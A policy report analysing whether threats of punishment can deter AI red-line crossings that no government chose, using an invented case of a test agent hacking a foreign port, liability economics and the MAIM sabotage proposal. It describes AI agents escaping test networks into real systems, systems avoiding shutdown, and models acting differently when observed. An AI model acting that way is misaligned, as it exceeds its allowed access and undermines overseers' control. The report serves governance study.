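# Whether deterrence by punishment can prevent AI crossings that no government chose

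## What deterrence assumes, and crossings that no government chose

Deterrence means keeping others from doing something by changing what they expect to gain or lose from it. Governments have used it mainly to prevent nuclear attack, and most of the theory dates from the late 1940s to the mid-1960s. In recent years scientists, campaigners and some political leaders have proposed red lines for artificial intelligence, which are prohibitions that states declare inviolable. They cover what AI systems do or what people use them for. States could back these lines, as they back nuclear ones, by threatening to punish whoever breaks them. But an AI system's behaviour can also break a red line when no government ordered or approved it. This report calls any event that breaks a red line a crossing, and an event of this kind an unintended crossing. People who work on AI governance disagree about whether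 a threat of punishment can prevent unintended crossings, and much of the disagreement is about whose choices the threat would have to change.

### A port in country B

Suppose that countries A and B have signed a red line under which AI systems must not break into computer systems. A company in country A is testing an agent, an AI model that pursues a goal in steps using tools such as a browser or the ability to run code. The agent's goal is to find flaws in the software that runs container ports, and the company has built practice copies of that software for it to attack. An engineer has left open a route from the test network to the internet because closing it would have delayed the test by a week. The agent finds the route and breaks into the computer systems of a real port in country B that runs the same software. The port's cranes stop for six days. The company works out what happened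 from its logs on the second day, but officials in country A only hear about it on the third, from country B's ambassador.

Nobody in A's government knew about the test or wanted B's port to stop. The case is invented, but it resembles a real one. In July 2026, agents under test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, 22 political leaders signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a statement launched by the Finnish president and the Norwegian prime minister. It cites AI systems "gaining unauthorized access to real-world systems".

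Now suppose that country B had announced in advance that it would answer any crossing with sanctions. Would the port have been safer?

### The classical condition

The Cold War study *Deterrence and Defense* (Snyder, 1961) distinguishes two ways to deter an attacker. Deterrence by denial makes the act unlikely to succeed, as an army does when it is strong enough to hold a border. Deterrence by punishment threatens to retaliate against whoever commits the act but doesn't change its chance of success, as with missiles aimed at the attacker's cities. In the port case, B would use denial by fixing the port's software and punishment by announcing sanctions.

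The economist Thomas Schelling built *Arms and Influence* (1966) around the second method. He treated the power to hurt as bargaining power. In his account, it works only if the other side can avoid the hurt through its own conduct, so every deterrent threat contains a promise to hold back if the other side does.

The condition for success fits on one line. In the form that Wikipedia's article *Deterrence theory* gives, the threatened party refrains when

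p × C > q × G

where p is the probability that the punishment comes, C its cost to the threatened party, q the probability that the forbidden act succeeds, and G the gain if it does. When success is certain, q is 1 and the condition is simply that the expected punishment exceeds the gain. Denial works by lowering q, and punishment by raising p or C. Take a government that could gain 10 billion dollars from an attack with an even chance of success, and that puts the chance of punishment at one in five and its cost at 40 billion. It compares an expected loss of 8 billion with an expected gain of 5 billion, and stays at home.

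In the same formula, G is zero for country A because it had no use for a stopped port in country B. Any credible threat therefore satisfies the condition. By the theory's standard, B's threat worked because A's government refrained, but the port stopped anyway. If B had threatened sanctions ten times as heavy, the condition would still have been met, and the attack would still have happened unless the heavier threat had changed some other decision.

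### What the condition takes for granted

The formula assumes that someone chooses the act, controls whether it happens, and weighs costs.

Deterrence assumes that the party facing punishment chose the act. In the port case, the government did not, and neither did the company if the act is the break-in. The engineer chose to leave a route open, which is a different act and usually a harmless one.

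The assumption of control fails only in part. On the day of the crossing, A's officials could not have stopped the agent because they did not know it existed. The company could have, if anyone had been reading the logs as they came in. Before that day, both could have made the crossing less likely. The company could have closed the route, and the government could have required companies to show an inspector how they seal off such tests. But neither had the control that the classical theory gives a head of state, who decides whether to attack.

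The assumption that the threatened party weighs costs still holds, at least for the government and the company, so the question remains open. A's government cares about sanctions, but it had no decision to make that the threat of sanctions could have influenced.

Schelling's promise is also hard to keep here. If B imposes its sanctions, it punishes a government that complied with B's demand, and other governments will see that holding back did not protect A. If B imposes no sanctions, some of those governments may claim that their next deliberate attack was a testing accident.

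### Three parties a threat could address

Country B has no channel through which to threaten the model that carried out the break-in. Whatever reaches the model comes through its training and its inputs, and the company in country A controls most of both. It is also unclear what would count as a penalty for a model. Deletion or retraining is the obvious candidate, and some experts worry about systems that would act to avoid it. *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, The Future Society's summary of a closed meeting of 76 experts in London in December 2025, lists systems that try to avoid shutdown among the risks participants raised, along with models that behave differently under observation. A model that responds to a threatened penalty may change its behaviour only while someone is watching, and the threat would then produce concealment. For now, controlling the model looks like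 an engineering problem rather than a matter for bargaining.

The developer is a more promising target for deterrence. It did not choose the break-in, but it made the choices that led to it, and it has money, licences and executives to worry about. Several politicians have focused on developers. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told the Security Council on 24 November 2026 that the companies that build these systems must be held accountable, as the makers of aircraft and medicines are, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). A day earlier, at a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, the country's prime minister, Mia Mottley, was asked about a case very like that of the port, in which an AI agent hacks a Barbadian bank. She favoured holding the laboratory behind the model accountable, according to UA.News' *UN Secretary-General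 Guterres calls for discussing global AI safety rules*. Emmanuel Macron, the French president, spoke at the same summit. His remark, as reported in dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*, seems to mean that companies should have to accept a set of AI security principles, the Paris Call, before they get access to markets. A developer can estimate the revenue it would lose without that access and include the loss in its plans.

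B has no authority over a company in A. It may be able to shut the company out of B's market, but if B is a small country, the company would lose little.

That leaves the government of A, the classical target of deterrence and one that B already deals with. A's government controls neither the agent nor the test network, but it does control the law under which the company operates. Threatening a government so that it restrains a private actor under its authority is indirect deterrence. In the port case, this would work only if B's threat worried A's ministers, the ministers imposed rules on the company, the company spent a week closing the route, and the agent therefore never found the port. Any of these steps can fail. Ministers may think an accident too unlikely to act on. The company may satisfy the inspector but change little, or do everything asked of it and still miss a second route.

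### Red lines on use and on behaviour

How much the port case matters depends on what states decide to prohibit. The proposals so far mix two kinds of red line. Those on use limit what people may do with an AI system, and those on behaviour limit what the system itself may do, whatever anyone has asked of it.

The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, a March 2025 paper by Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and eight others, uses surveillance to illustrate the difference between limits on how people use AI and limits on how AI behaves. The European Union's AI Act restricts how people may use AI-based video surveillance. A behavioural line would forbid an agent to spy through webcams even if doing so would help it with a legitimate request. According to the paper, governments would typically punish violations of use limits after the fact, as they do with other human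 conduct. For behavioural limits, they might combine such penalties with requirements that a developer must meet before release, depending on how severe the harm is and how feasible prevention is.

Its list of candidate behavioural lines has nine entries. AI systems must not

- copy themselves autonomously
- break into computer systems
- advise on weapons of mass destruction
- physically attack people
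- impersonate a human
- defame real people
- conduct unauthorised surveillance
- pass on private information
- discriminate

Russell and his colleagues wanted a red line to be clear, obviously warranted and the same everywhere, and they conceded that some of their own candidates fall short. Defamation law varies between countries, for instance, and whether advice on a weapon is useful depends on what the person asking already knows. The prohibition on breaking into computers, which the agent in the port case violated, meets all three criteria fairly well.

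The largest campaign is the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society launched in September 2025 and still run. More than 300 prominent figures have signed it. It urges governments to agree on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026, and it gives examples without endorsing any particular line. Some concern how people use AI, such as giving an AI system nuclear launch authority, deploying autonomous weapons without meaningful human control, and mass surveillance. Others concern how AI systems behave, and cover offensive cyber agents, help with weapons of mass destruction, self-replication, and systems that nobody can switch off once control is lost.

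The wording of these last examples matters for deterrence. The self-replication line on the World Economic Forum list forbids AI systems to copy themselves, which can happen without anyone deciding that it should. The campaign would prohibit "the development and deployment" of systems able to do so without human authorisation. People develop and deploy systems, so under that wording a crossing is someone's choice, even if the system never copies itself. In the port case, the agent crossed a line against break-ins by AI systems when it got into the port. If there had been a line against testing attack agents on a network with a route to the internet, an engineer working to a deadline would have crossed it a week earlier.

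States have drawn few lines of either kind. Some prohibitions on use exist, including the European Union's bans on public social scoring and other practices, and the 2024 agreement between the presidents of the United States and China that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons. Governments meeting in Geneva on 21 November 2026 agreed only to continue talks on autonomous weapons for two more years, as the Associated Press reported in *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

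There is less on behaviour. In their September statement, Finland's president and his fellow signatories ask for mandatory testing before release, shared reporting of serious incidents, and consideration of whether the UN should have an institution that convenes states "when capability thresholds are crossed". They name no thresholds or penalties. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* notes that the United States, China, Britain and France were not among the first signatories. The first two are home to most of the leading developers. By November, 32 states and the European Commission had signed, according to HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*.

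The organisers of the Global Call marked its first anniversary with AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), which still asks governments to open negotiations on international thresholds. Two months later, in Bridgetown, five weeks before the Global Call's deadline, Guterres asked governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, as Xinhua reported in *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The UN's technology envoy describes that framework as neither a treaty nor a regulation. For now, any threat to punish unintended crossings would have to enforce lines that governments have not yet agreed on.

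### Whether penalties come too late

*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, makes an influential argument that such a threat would be the wrong tool even if the lines existed. The post, which carries a disclaimer that its views are not the OECD's, accepts that liability, fines and criminal penalties may deal with some harms, but argues that they "cannot deter behaviours that lead to irreversible loss of human control". It would have developers prove in advance that their systems will stay within the lines, as the operator of a nuclear plant must show an extremely low probability of failure before switching it on. A developer who could not prove this would have to redesign the system.

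The claim does not cover unintended crossings that can be reversed, such as the one in country B, where the port was working again after a week.

Even when a crossing is irreversible, irreversibility alone cannot explain why penalties fail to deter it. Nuclear war is about as irreversible as anything gets, yet nuclear threats are meant to work before any war starts. Two other reasons matter more: nobody chooses the behaviour, and punishment requires someone able to punish. Nuclear states spent heavily to ensure that some of their missiles would survive an attack, so that the threat to use them stayed believable. If humans have permanently lost control of powerful AI systems, it is hard to say which court or government would enforce a penalty, and developers can see that too.

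The opposing view is that a threat can influence earlier decisions. The World Economic Forum paper lists fines and liability among penalties "aimed at deterring future violations", though it adds that they might not be enough for high-stakes systems without measures taken in advance. Such penalties could change how much care a developer or a government takes, meaning how much time and effort it puts into making an unintended crossing less likely. In the port case, taking care would have meant a week's delay, and someone decided against it. That decision meets all the assumptions of the classical theory, because someone made it, controlled the outcome and was already weighing the consequences. Had the company expected a heavy penalty for leaving the route open, it might have accepted the delay.

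The proposal for proof in advance also depends on threats of this sort, because developers could choose to release a system without the required proof and something has to deter them. Under the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, national regulators would impose "severe penalties".

The two positions differ less over whether threats can change decisions than over how far better decisions would reduce crossings. The OECD.AI post is pessimistic on the second point, concluding that developers probably cannot show that their present language models will not cross a given line. A developer who cannot prove that a crossing will never happen may still be able to make one much rarer, and if so, a penalty for carelessness could help. If care makes little difference, a developer can escape the penalty only by not building or testing such agents. Country B might be content with that, but Country A, which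 has its own reasons for wanting the company to succeed, probably would not.

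## A model of punishing carelessness instead of intent

In the port case, a threat could have changed only the decision to leave the route open. Economists have studied threats to punish carelessness since the 1970s, mostly to learn how accident law affects people such as drivers and factory owners. A simple version of their model shows how large the threat has to be.

### How large the penalty has to be

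Suppose a developer tests agents all year. Without special care, the chance that one of them causes an unintended crossing during the year is p0. Care costs the developer c and lowers the chance to p1. After a crossing, the developer pays a penalty S with probability d, which is below 1 because the punishing state may not notice the crossing, fail to trace it, or choose not to pursue it.

A careless developer expects to lose d × p0 × S over the year. A careful one expects to lose d × p1 × S and also spends c. Care is the cheaper course when

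d × (p0 − p1) × S > c

Suppose care costs $100 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of a crossing from 10% to 2%, and that d is one half. Care then lowers the yearly chance of paying the penalty S from 5% to 1%. That reduction saves an expected $100 million a year if S is $2.5 billion, so care saves the developer money only if S is larger. If S is $3 billion, a careless developer expects to lose $150 million a year and a careful one $130 million, including the cost of care. If S is $2 billion, the careless developer expects to lose $100 million and the careful one $120 million, so a developer that considers only money would not take care.

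This is the classical condition applied to carelessness instead of a deliberate crossing. The gain is the $100 million that a developer is certain to save by being careless, and the probability of punishment is replaced by the extra probability of a crossing that carelessness adds. But the threat can't reduce the risk further than care does, and a developer that does everything asked of it still has a 2% chance of a crossing each year, or about 18% over ten years.

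The table gives the penalty that S must exceed for different values of d and p1, with c still at $100 million and p0 at 10%.

| Yearly chance of a crossing with care (p1) | d = 1 | d = 0.5 | d = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $1.25 billion | $2.5 billion | $12.5 billion |
| 5% | $2 billion | $4 billion | $20 billion |
| 9% | $10 billion | $20 billion | $100 billion |
| 9.9% | $100 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
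| 10% | no penalty is enough | no penalty is enough | no penalty is enough |

In theory, a punisher can make up for poor detection with a heavier penalty. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2008) describes the same correction for courts. If an injurer has to pay only with probability q, raising the damages to 1/q times the harm restores the incentive. A heavier penalty can't make up for ineffective care in the same way. If care lowers a developer's crossing rate only from 10% to 9%, instead of to 2%, the penalty has to be eight times as large, and it reduces the rate by only one percentage point. How far effort lowers crossing rates in practice is therefore the most important unknown in the model.

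The developer also acts on its own estimate of these probabilities, which may be wrong. If it underestimates the risk, deterring it takes a larger penalty. A developer that puts its risk at 1% without care and 0.2% with it, when the true figures are ten times higher, would have to face a penalty of $25 billion before it took care.

### When the punisher cannot see care

So far the penalty has followed any crossing, whatever the developer did beforehand. It would be fairer to punish only carelessness, but a foreign government can usually see the crossing and not how careful the developer was. Economists call this a problem of hidden action, and the standard treatment is Holmstrom's *Moral hazard and observability* (1979). One of its examples is a repairman whose effort determines how long, on average, a machine runs before it breaks. The owner can see when the machine breaks but not how hard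 the repairman worked. If she could see his effort, she could penalise him for slacking and not for bad luck. Since she can't, his pay has to depend on when the machine breaks. In the best contract, penalties and bonuses vary with how strongly the outcome suggests that he did less than he should have.

In the worked example, a careless company is five times as likely to cause a crossing as a careful one. If officials in country B initially think a company is equally likely to be careful or careless, they should put the chance that it was careless at 83% after a crossing. If care only lowered the risk from 10% to 9%, they should put that chance at just 53%, and they would be punishing little more than luck. In either case, they learn almost nothing from a year without a crossing.

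Holmstrom also proves that any further information about the agent's action, however imperfect, allows a contract that leaves both sides better off. Country B therefore has reason to ask for test logs and inspection reports even if it doesn't fully trust them. A careful company should want B to have them too, because B would then penalize it less often for bad luck.

### Negligence and strict liability

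A punisher that can partly observe how careful the developer was has to choose a rule. Under strict liability, the developer is punished after any crossing, however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it is punished only if it took less than a required level of care, so someone has to set that level.

American lawyers often start from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a decision by the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, about a barge full of flour that sank in New York Harbor in January 1944. The barge's attendant had gone ashore the evening before. Workers from a tug adjusted the mooring lines badly, a group of barges drifted off, and a tanker's propeller made a hole in this one. Two tugs with pumps could have kept it afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak. Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability P that the barge would break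 away, the gravity L of the injury if it did, and the burden B of adequate precautions. The owner is at fault if B is less than P × L. The court held that someone should have been aboard during daylight working hours, so the barge's owner bore a third of the loss from the sinking.

Economists have since compared the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. In the worked example, care costs $100 million and prevents an average of 0.08 crossings a year, so it is worth taking if a crossing does more than $1.25 billion of harm. This test works poorly for some red lines. If an agent breaks into a port's computers and changes nothing, the harm is small, and the Hand formula would excuse a developer that had spent nothing to prevent it. States that want the line to apply anyway would have to set the required level of care themselves.

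Once they had, the negligence rule would give the developer a sharper incentive. A careful developer pays no penalty, so a developer deciding whether to take care compares the $100 million cost with the whole expected penalty for carelessness, d × p0 × S. S then has to exceed only $2 billion, instead of $2.5 billion under strict liability. Because that threshold doesn't depend on p1, a penalty just over $2 billion would be enough even if care lowered the risk only to 9%, where strict liability would need $20 billion. But in that case crossings would continue almost as before, and every developer could show that it had complied.

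The drawback of a negligence rule is that the punisher must know more. Under strict liability, as Shavell notes, a court only has to observe the harm, while under negligence it must also work out the right level of care and observe the actual one. The rule can still work when investigators make mistakes. If B's investigators judge a developer's care correctly four times out of five, the penalty has to exceed about $2.6 billion, slightly more than under strict liability, but a careful developer pays it on average once in 500 years instead of once in 100. If investigators never made mistakes, the threat would lead every developer to take care and nobody would ever pay. One reason Shavell gives for why courts still find negligence is that firms cannot control their employees, which is one way to describe the engineer and the open route.

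Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, describes a further weakness of negligence rules. A driver who takes due care does not pay for accidents, so he will drive even for trivial reasons, although every extra mile adds to the danger to pedestrians. Under strict liability he would count that danger as a cost. Similarly, a developer that meets the required standard has no reason to run fewer tests. If each programme of tests has a 2% chance of a crossing, ten careful programmes have an 18% chance of at least one, and the developer would not be liable for it under a negligence rule.

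### Offenders who cannot pay

Every figure so far is for a developer that can pay S. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986), a person with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000, because he can't lose more than he has. Shavell's larger example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses.

A start-up worth $1 billion that tests the same agents as the developer above can lose at most $1 billion, whatever penalty B announces. Carelessness costs it an expected $50 million a year and care costs about $110 million, so it stays careless even if B threatens a penalty of $50 billion. The table suggests offsetting poor detection with a heavier penalty, but this stops working once the penalty exceeds what the offender can pay. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*,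 point out that economists had treated offenders who escape detection and offenders who can't pay as one problem, and they propose separating them. In the model here, poor detection is a low d and inability to pay is a cap on S, and a heavier penalty can compensate only for the low d.

Shavell found that the shortfall in care is smaller under negligence than under strict liability, because under negligence taking care removes liability altogether instead of making it less likely. According to *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, the shortfall is smaller under strict liability if care costs money instead of effort. The example here is too coarse to show this reversal, since the developer can only take care or not. A company needs about $2 billion in assets before negligence makes it take care, and nearly $2.5 billion before strict liability does.

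Governments don't go bankrupt in the same way, but the punishment they can face is also limited. For example, country B can't withhold more trade than it has with country A.

One remedy Shavell lists is to make liable someone who has some control over the party that can't pay. Threatening A's government over the start-up's conduct has the same structure. He also lists minimum asset requirements, which often come with compulsory insurance. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance as Solution to the Judgment-Proof Problem*, finds that such insurance tends to improve care when the insurer can observe it and to weaken care when it can't. An insurer that can't tell a sealed test network from a leaky one would charge the same premium for both.

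The remaining remedy is to punish carelessness without waiting for a crossing. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, lists inability to pay and the chance of never facing a lawsuit among four factors for choosing between penalties after harm and safety rules before it. In the model, suppose inspectors visit during the year and find missing care with probability m, whether or not a crossing has happened. The developer takes care if m × S exceeds c. If m is one half, a penalty just above $200 million is enough, and the start-up can pay that. Practice-based rules like this work even for crossings too rare or too destructive to punish afterwards, but they depend on inspectors knowing which practices matter and on access that country A might refuse to give to B.

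### Punishing what everyone believes was an accident

If the threat works, developers take care, and the crossings that still happen are bad luck. Country B knows this, but it still has to sanction a party that it believes took care.

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, analysed the same difficulty in a cartel. The firms agree to limit production to keep the price high, but each would profit by secretly producing more. They cannot see each other's output, only the market price, which falls when a firm cheats but also when demand is weak. So they agree on a trigger price. Whenever the market price drops below it, they all return to ordinary competition for a fixed time, which lowers everyone's profits.

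No firm ever cheats in the model's equilibrium. Every firm can work this out, so they all know that a low price means weak demand, but price wars still happen. Green and Porter explain that if the firms ignored low prices, none of them would find it worthwhile to keep holding back production. In their illustration, a price war breaks out about once a year and lasts ten weeks, which is close to Porter's estimates for the American rail freight cartel of the 1880s.

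A state can make the same calculation. Suppose that each crossing does B $1 billion of harm and that sanctions cost B an amount k each time it imposes them. While B's threat holds, the developer takes care and B suffers a crossing in 2% of years instead of 10%. This saves B an average of $80 million a year, less 1% of k for the sanctions it sometimes has to impose. Suppose also that once B lets a crossing pass, nobody believes the threat again. If B discounts the future by a tenth a year, a saving that starts next year is worth nine times its annual amount. B then does better by punishing, even when it is sure the crossing was an accident, as long as k is below about $660 million. The sanctions need to cost the developer more than $2.5 billion, so they have to cost the developer about four times as much as they cost B.

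The result depends heavily on how much care lowers the risk. If care lowers it only to 9%, B will spend no more than about $64 million on punishing, while the penalty it has to inflict rises to $20 billion. The sanction would have to hurt its target about 300 times as much as it hurts B, and no ordinary sanction does that.

Even in the favourable case, the comparison with a cartel makes the threat look stronger than it is. During a price war, a firm that holds back its output alone only loses by it, so the punishment enforces itself once it starts. Sanctions don't enforce themselves, because B can lift them at any moment. A's ministers will tell B, truthfully, that their company followed the rules, and both governments would be better off that week if B lifted the sanctions. Green and Porter also restrict their model to industries that are stable over time, where firms have an accurate idea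 of each other's costs. Governments have no comparable knowledge of AI, since they don't know p0 or p1, and both change with every generation of models.

A penalty that follows automatically from a schedule agreed in advance would be easier to carry out than one B decides on in anger. Insurance deductibles offer a precedent. Holmstrom shows that when an insurer can't see how careful its customers are, the best policy makes them pay part of any loss, and few people take this as an accusation. A fixed fine or a suspension of market access for a few months could work similarly. It would also partly keep Schelling's promise, since care would lower A's risk of punishment from 5% a year to 1%. Large penalties are much less credible. A government that considers itself innocent may retaliate, which raises k, and military punishment for an event that B itself calls an accident is hard to imagine outside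 the gravest cases.

### The reward for hiding a crossing

The developer's expected penalty is d × p × S, where p is the chance of a crossing, and it can shrink this by lowering d as well as by lowering p. It might keep fewer logs, route its tests through servers in another country, or make its engineers sign strict confidentiality agreements. Say that this costs h and lowers the chance of punishment after a crossing from d0 to d1. Concealment then pays the developer more than care does when

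(d0 − d1) × p0 × S − h > d0 × (p0 − p1) × S − c

If care and concealment cost the same, concealment is the better strategy when it cuts d, the chance of punishment, by a larger fraction than care cuts the chance of a crossing. In the worked example, care cuts the chance of a crossing by four fifths, so concealment would have to lower d from one half to below one tenth.

But hiding crossings is usually cheaper than preventing them. Suppose hiding costs h = $10 million and lowers d only from 0.5 to 0.3. With S at $3 billion, the developer expects to lose $150 million if it does nothing, $130 million if it takes care, $128 million if it does both, and $100 million if it only hides its crossings. The penalty would have made the developer take care if it couldn't hide crossings, but now the developer hides them instead, and they continue at 10% a year. B would have to raise the penalty to nearly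 $4.2 billion to make the developer take care, and the developer would still hide the crossings that occurred.

The temptation is even stronger after a crossing, when care can no longer prevent it. The developer can then spend $10 million to lower its chance of a $3 billion penalty by 20 percentage points, which reduces the expected penalty by $600 million. In the port case, the threat of a heavier penalty would have given the company more reason to stay silent while B's engineers were still looking for the cause.

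The incentive to hide a crossing is stronger under strict liability, because even a careful developer gains by hiding one. Under a negligence rule, a careful developer can use its logs to show that it took care, so it has a reason to keep them and hand them over, and only careless developers gain from losing them.

A discount for confessing also helps. If the developer hides nothing and d is one half, a $3 billion penalty means it expects to lose $1.5 billion after a crossing, so it will report itself if the reduced penalty is a little under that. The discount doesn't weaken the incentive to take care. Care makes a crossing eight percentage points less likely each year, which is still worth about $120 million a year when the penalty is a certain $1.5 billion. When concealment is as cheap and effective as in the example above, the developer reports only if the reduced penalty is below about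 $910 million. Care is then worth about $73 million a year, less than it costs, so B has to raise the full penalty above $4.1 billion to get both care and honest reports.

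## Deterrence by denial, including threats to sabotage AI projects

A developer threatened with punishment can hide its crossings instead of preventing them. Denial, the other method in Snyder's distinction, leaves less room for this because part of it doesn't depend on anyone's decision. A border fortress dissuades a general only if he expects to lose, but its walls also stop troops who get lost in fog and never planned an attack.

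Only the defenses themselves help directly against an unintended crossing. Better port software in country B might have kept the agent out, but it would not have affected decisions in country A's government, where no minister was considering whether an attack on the port would succeed.

The agent chooses in a limited sense, since it picks its next step partly by what seems likely to work. A well-defended port may therefore deter it. But the agent loses nothing by failing, and it could move to a port in country C that runs older software.

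### Automatic limits

Blocking can also happen at the company's end. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) separates incidents in which an AI system deliberately works against human control from accidental ones, such as when many systems interact faster than people can supervise them. Against a hostile system, he recommends measures that officials authorise step by step and keep in place until they are sure the threat is over. For accidents, he recommends circuit breakers, which act automatically and reset quickly. Stock exchanges already halt trading automatically when prices plunge, and nuclear reactors shut down automatically when readings leave the safe range.

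Inside a company, the equivalents are automated kill switches, sealed test environments, limits on how fast a system may act by itself, and points where a person must approve the next step. If the breaker fails, the system should end up disconnected. Gruetzemacher expects little political resistance to such devices because other industries already use them.

His scheme is for catastrophes, and a six-day port closure falls far below his threshold. Still, a breaker that cut off the test network as soon as an agent contacted an outside address would have protected the port without anyone reading the logs. He is more cautious at the largest scale, because a false alarm that shut down a country's power supply could itself be a catastrophe.

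### Defence compared with a threat

Sealing the company's test network would protect every port in the world, but the network is in country A, so B can influence it only through a threat or an agreement. B can harden its own systems without anyone's consent. Its defences would work equally well against a start-up too poor to fear a penalty, a company that hides its crossings, and a government that attacks on purpose, so B wouldn't need to find out which it was dealing with.

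In the worked example, each crossing does B $1 billion of harm. Defences that stop half of all break-ins save B $50 million a year for each careless developer whose agents might reach it, and $10 million for each careful one. The same defences work against every developer's agents, so with twenty careless developers they save B $1 billion a year.

Defence can also weaken a threat. In the example, a penalty of $3 billion was enough to make the developer take care. Once B's defences stop half of the break-ins, a careless developer causes a crossing in 5% of years instead of 10%, and a careful one in 1% instead of 2%. Carelessness then costs the developer an expected $75 million a year, while care costs $115 million, including the $100 million spent on it. The developer stops taking care, and B suffers a crossing in 5% of years, up from 2% under the threat alone. To restore the incentive, B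 could raise the penalty above $5 billion, or punish the attempts that its defences stop as well as those that get through. If B traces attempts as reliably as it traces crossings, the developer takes care again and crossings fall to 1%.

It is uncertain how much B can block. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) points out that operators of critical infrastructure often leave known software flaws open for years or even decades, because the systems must run without interruption or the supplier has gone out of business. A defender has to deal with every flaw because an attacker needs only one. Politics is also an obstacle. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), written from Los Alamos National Laboratory, describes a deep reluctance to pay in advance for protection against threats that may never materialise.

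### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* also contains the best-known proposal for using denial against another country's AI projects. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang founded Scale AI. They argue that no major power would let a rival gain sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that saw a rival getting close would sabotage its project, and if every state expects this, none should try to gain sole control. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

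Their example of an escalation ladder starts with espionage, then moves to covert interference with training, open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them, and physical attacks on the same targets. At the top, states attack or threaten things unrelated to AI.

The threat applies to "destabilizing" projects. The clearest case is what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research with no human involvement. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at 100 times human pace. Even if this sped up overall progress only tenfold, a decade of development would fit into a year. They think a state that ran such a process at full speed with today's safeguards would probably lose control of it.

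Loss of control is one of their two grounds for sabotage. If a rival keeps control of a vastly more powerful AI, other states are at the rival's mercy, and if the rival loses control, they are also in danger. A state considering sabotage therefore doesn't have to predict which will happen.

Threats of sabotage are attractive for preventing unintended crossings mainly because they apply to an earlier choice. Nobody chooses to lose control of an AI system, but a government does choose to start an automated research programme, or to tolerate a company that runs one, and it can weigh the risk of sabotage when making that choice. Sabotage also comes before the loss of control, so the objection that penalties arrive too late doesn't apply. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, add that MAIM is pre-emption, not retaliation. It doesn't depend on attribution,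 because the prospect of sabotage can deter a project whoever might carry it out.

However, the proposal covers few crossings. The company in the port case was testing agents on port software, and nobody would attack a data centre over that. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to distinguish destabilising projects from ordinary commercial AI so that they leave ordinary AI alone.

### Whether a rival could see the line

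David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence, assessed the proposal against seven conditions for successful deterrence in *Refining MAIM* (2025). The unwanted act must be impossible without crossing the red line, and the deterrer must be able to monitor the line and communicate it clearly. The deterrer's capability and will must be credible. The last two conditions come from classical deterrence theory. The threatened loss must exceed the gain, and the other side must weigh the loss against the gain.

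He considers the lines the main weakness. A developer that builds a better programming model also gets a better AI researcher, whether or not it wanted one. Developers can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and its abilities may keep improving after training. Foreign governments know even less. Automation also happens gradually, so there may be no day on which a rival can say that the line has been crossed. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think the early stages of AI speeding up its own development are arguably already visible.

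MIRI also finds the plan for inspections circular. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give states leverage to demand inspections. But a state can't make a convincing threat about a line it can't monitor, and it needs the inspections to monitor that line.

Jason Ross Arnold writes in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that the United States might see China stockpiling chips, conclude that it was racing ahead and sabotage what was really a national cloud computing project. It might also miss a new algorithm that needed few chips. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a model that had taken far less infrastructure than rival American models. Arnold also expects progress to come in bursts and across many laboratories, and he notes that spying to monitor a project looks much like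 spying to copy it.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have indicated that they might respond to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, and rivals seem unwilling to test that threshold. States can begin with a vague line and clarify it in talks or through small acts of sabotage that signal displeasure. They also say that, in most projections, a recursion would take months or years to reach superintelligence, which would leave time to react.

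This answers the objection about vagueness better than the one about monitoring. The United States would notice a cyberattack that brought down its power grid, even if it had never specified how severe an attack must be to draw a response. But it might not notice that a foreign laboratory had fully automated its research.

### Whether sabotage would be enough

Iskander Rehman and two fellow analysts at the RAND Corporation, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, objected that a state that gives up its project to avoid sabotage suffers essentially the same loss that sabotage would cause. By going ahead, the state therefore risks little more than the money it spends. If it values success at 100 times the cost of trying, a simple expected-value calculation favours trying unless sabotage has more than a 99% chance of working.

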